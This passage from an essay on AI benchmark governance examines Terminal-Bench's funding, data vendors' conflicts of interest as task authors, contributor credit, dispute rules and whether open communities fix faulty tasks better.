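Fable 5 went from just behind GPT-5.6 Sol to 7 points ahead. Anthropic's involvement doesn't explain the overall results well, because Sonnet 5 lost points and the other four models changed by similar, small amounts. The task set had also changed, and chance or different reasoning settings could account for some of the difference.

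The maintainers put the data behind their announcement on a public site, so readers can use it to settle this instead of guessing at motives. Anyone who is suspicious of the time limits can look for attempts by Fable 5 that passed only after the old limit. Readers couldn't do this with a closed benchmark that had the same funders.

A broader mix of funders would still be better. If each of ten companies paid a tenth of the cost, none could threaten the benchmark by withdrawing. Public money or a flat fee per entry would help too, and PeerBench's designers propose both.

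### Contributors with something to sell

Some of Terminal-Bench's contributors sell training data to the companies it ranks. Snorkel AI describes itself as a task author, data partner and supporter of the benchmark, and it sells a dataset called Terminal-Bench+. Turing, another data company, wrote tasks for Terminal-Bench 3.0 and says it uses the same design principles to build training and evaluation data. In its article about the benchmark, Turing invites readers to request samples.

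A company that helps write a benchmark knows what kinds of tasks it will contain. The company could sell developers similar tasks before the benchmark is released, which would raise their scores without anyone copying an answer. Its advantage over other data sellers shrinks once the benchmark's tasks are public, but by then a developer may have already trained a model on the tasks it bought.

These companies also employ some of the people best able to do the work, and excluding them would lose that expertise. Bauer's study of unsolvable tasks, for example, made the benchmark more accurate. Terminal-Bench-Science, a related benchmark led by Stanford researchers, is stricter and promises that scientists, rather than model developers or data vendors, will set its standard. A general benchmark could instead list the employers of each task's author and reviewers, and require at least one reviewer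 who doesn't work for a data seller or a ranked company.

Developers who submit repairs have a similar conflict of interest. Z.ai has models on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, and its audit led to many of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. An independent check worked in this case, because Buchanan and colleagues replaced most of Z.ai's repairs with different ones.

### Who does the work, and who is responsible?

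*Every Eval Ever* (2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough incentive to build alone. Volunteers can do some of the work. The *Contributing* page for an early version of Terminal-Bench offered two points for each accepted task and made contributors eligible for co-authorship of the benchmark's paper at six points, so three tasks were enough. Version 3.0 credits anyone who has at least one task accepted.

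Credit encourages people to write tasks but gives them little reason to answer bug reports two years later. It may also favour people whose employers pay them to contribute, which increases the influence of data sellers. Snorkel AI, which sells data, offers selected teams money and engineering help through its Open Benchmarks Grants. It increased the programme from $3 million to $30 million in October 2026 and launched a team to audit open benchmarks in November. This support pays for maintenance but makes the projects more dependent on Snorkel AI.

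A shared project can also leave nobody clearly responsible for an error. Reuel and colleagues wrote rules to address this problem and slow decisions in their own reporting project. Disputes go to a steering group, which decides by majority. If the vote is tied, the group waits 30 days for new evidence, and if it is still tied, nothing changes. Maintainers must declare conflicts of interest. If fewer than two maintainers remain active, the project posts a notice and makes only security and correctness fixes until it finds more maintainers.

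The project also promises to assess reports within 30 days, but only those tagged as governance or security issues. If a benchmark had the same rule, reports of wrong scores might have no deadline. HAL's leaderboard still showed doubled costs two months after Liu reported them, and a rule that covered scoring errors would have been more useful there than a steering group.

When two sources report different results for the same model, *Every Eval Ever* keeps both and shows that they disagree. Its maintainers make the final decision on contested issues, and corrections don't erase the original record. Keeping both results works for an archive, but a leaderboard eventually has to choose which one to rank.

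### Does community governance make benchmarks more accurate?

Community governance could make a benchmark more legitimate without making it more accurate. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that powerful organisations have captured AI evaluation for their own benefit, and calls on regulators to create forums where diverse groups can debate and contest decisions. This argument is strongest for questions such as how many coding and office tasks to include, because no experiment can find a mix that is correct for everyone. It therefore matters that people who use the results or are affected by them have a say. Terminal-Bench's community represents only some of these people, since it consists largely of those who build or study AI.

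A vote is much less useful for deciding whether a test contradicts its instructions, because that question has a right answer. The best evidence for community governance would be that communities find more of these faults and fix them correctly.

Terminal-Bench provides some evidence. In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), outside researchers investigated why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points below the older GPT-5 Codex in the same harness. They re-ran the test and found that the newer model timed out in 49% of attempts and the older one in 29%. On tasks where neither model timed out, the newer one led by 7 points, though this figure may be misleading because it leaves out the tasks that take longest. The timeouts were still a real problem, and the harness had never told the models about the time limit. Terminal-Bench 3.0 does tell agents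 how long they have.

Transluce needed only open tasks to make this discovery. Governance matters next, when someone has to accept a report and change the benchmark. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have done this repeatedly, but τ²-bench's have not. Terminal-Bench's repairs changed some scores substantially. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28.8% of the tokens in failed attempts at the repaired tasks went to work that counts as solvable in version 2.1. But the ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed, so the repairs helped less with comparing agents.

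Operators without an open community have also made large repairs to their benchmarks, including Scale AI with SWE-Bench Pro and Epoch AI with FrontierMath. Terminal-Bench has unusually generous sponsors and many users, and either could explain its progress just as well as its governance does. Nobody has compared benchmarks run with and without an open community while controlling for sponsorship and number of users.

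A fair experiment would take a set of sound tasks and insert known faults into some of them. A company's engineers and an open community would each get a copy, with the same budget and deadline. The researchers would then count the faults each group found and the sound tasks it damaged. The experiment would need many faults, because a difference measured on only a few could easily be luck. If there were 20 faults and the community found 16 while the company found 12, the difference of 20 percentage points would have a standard error of about 14.
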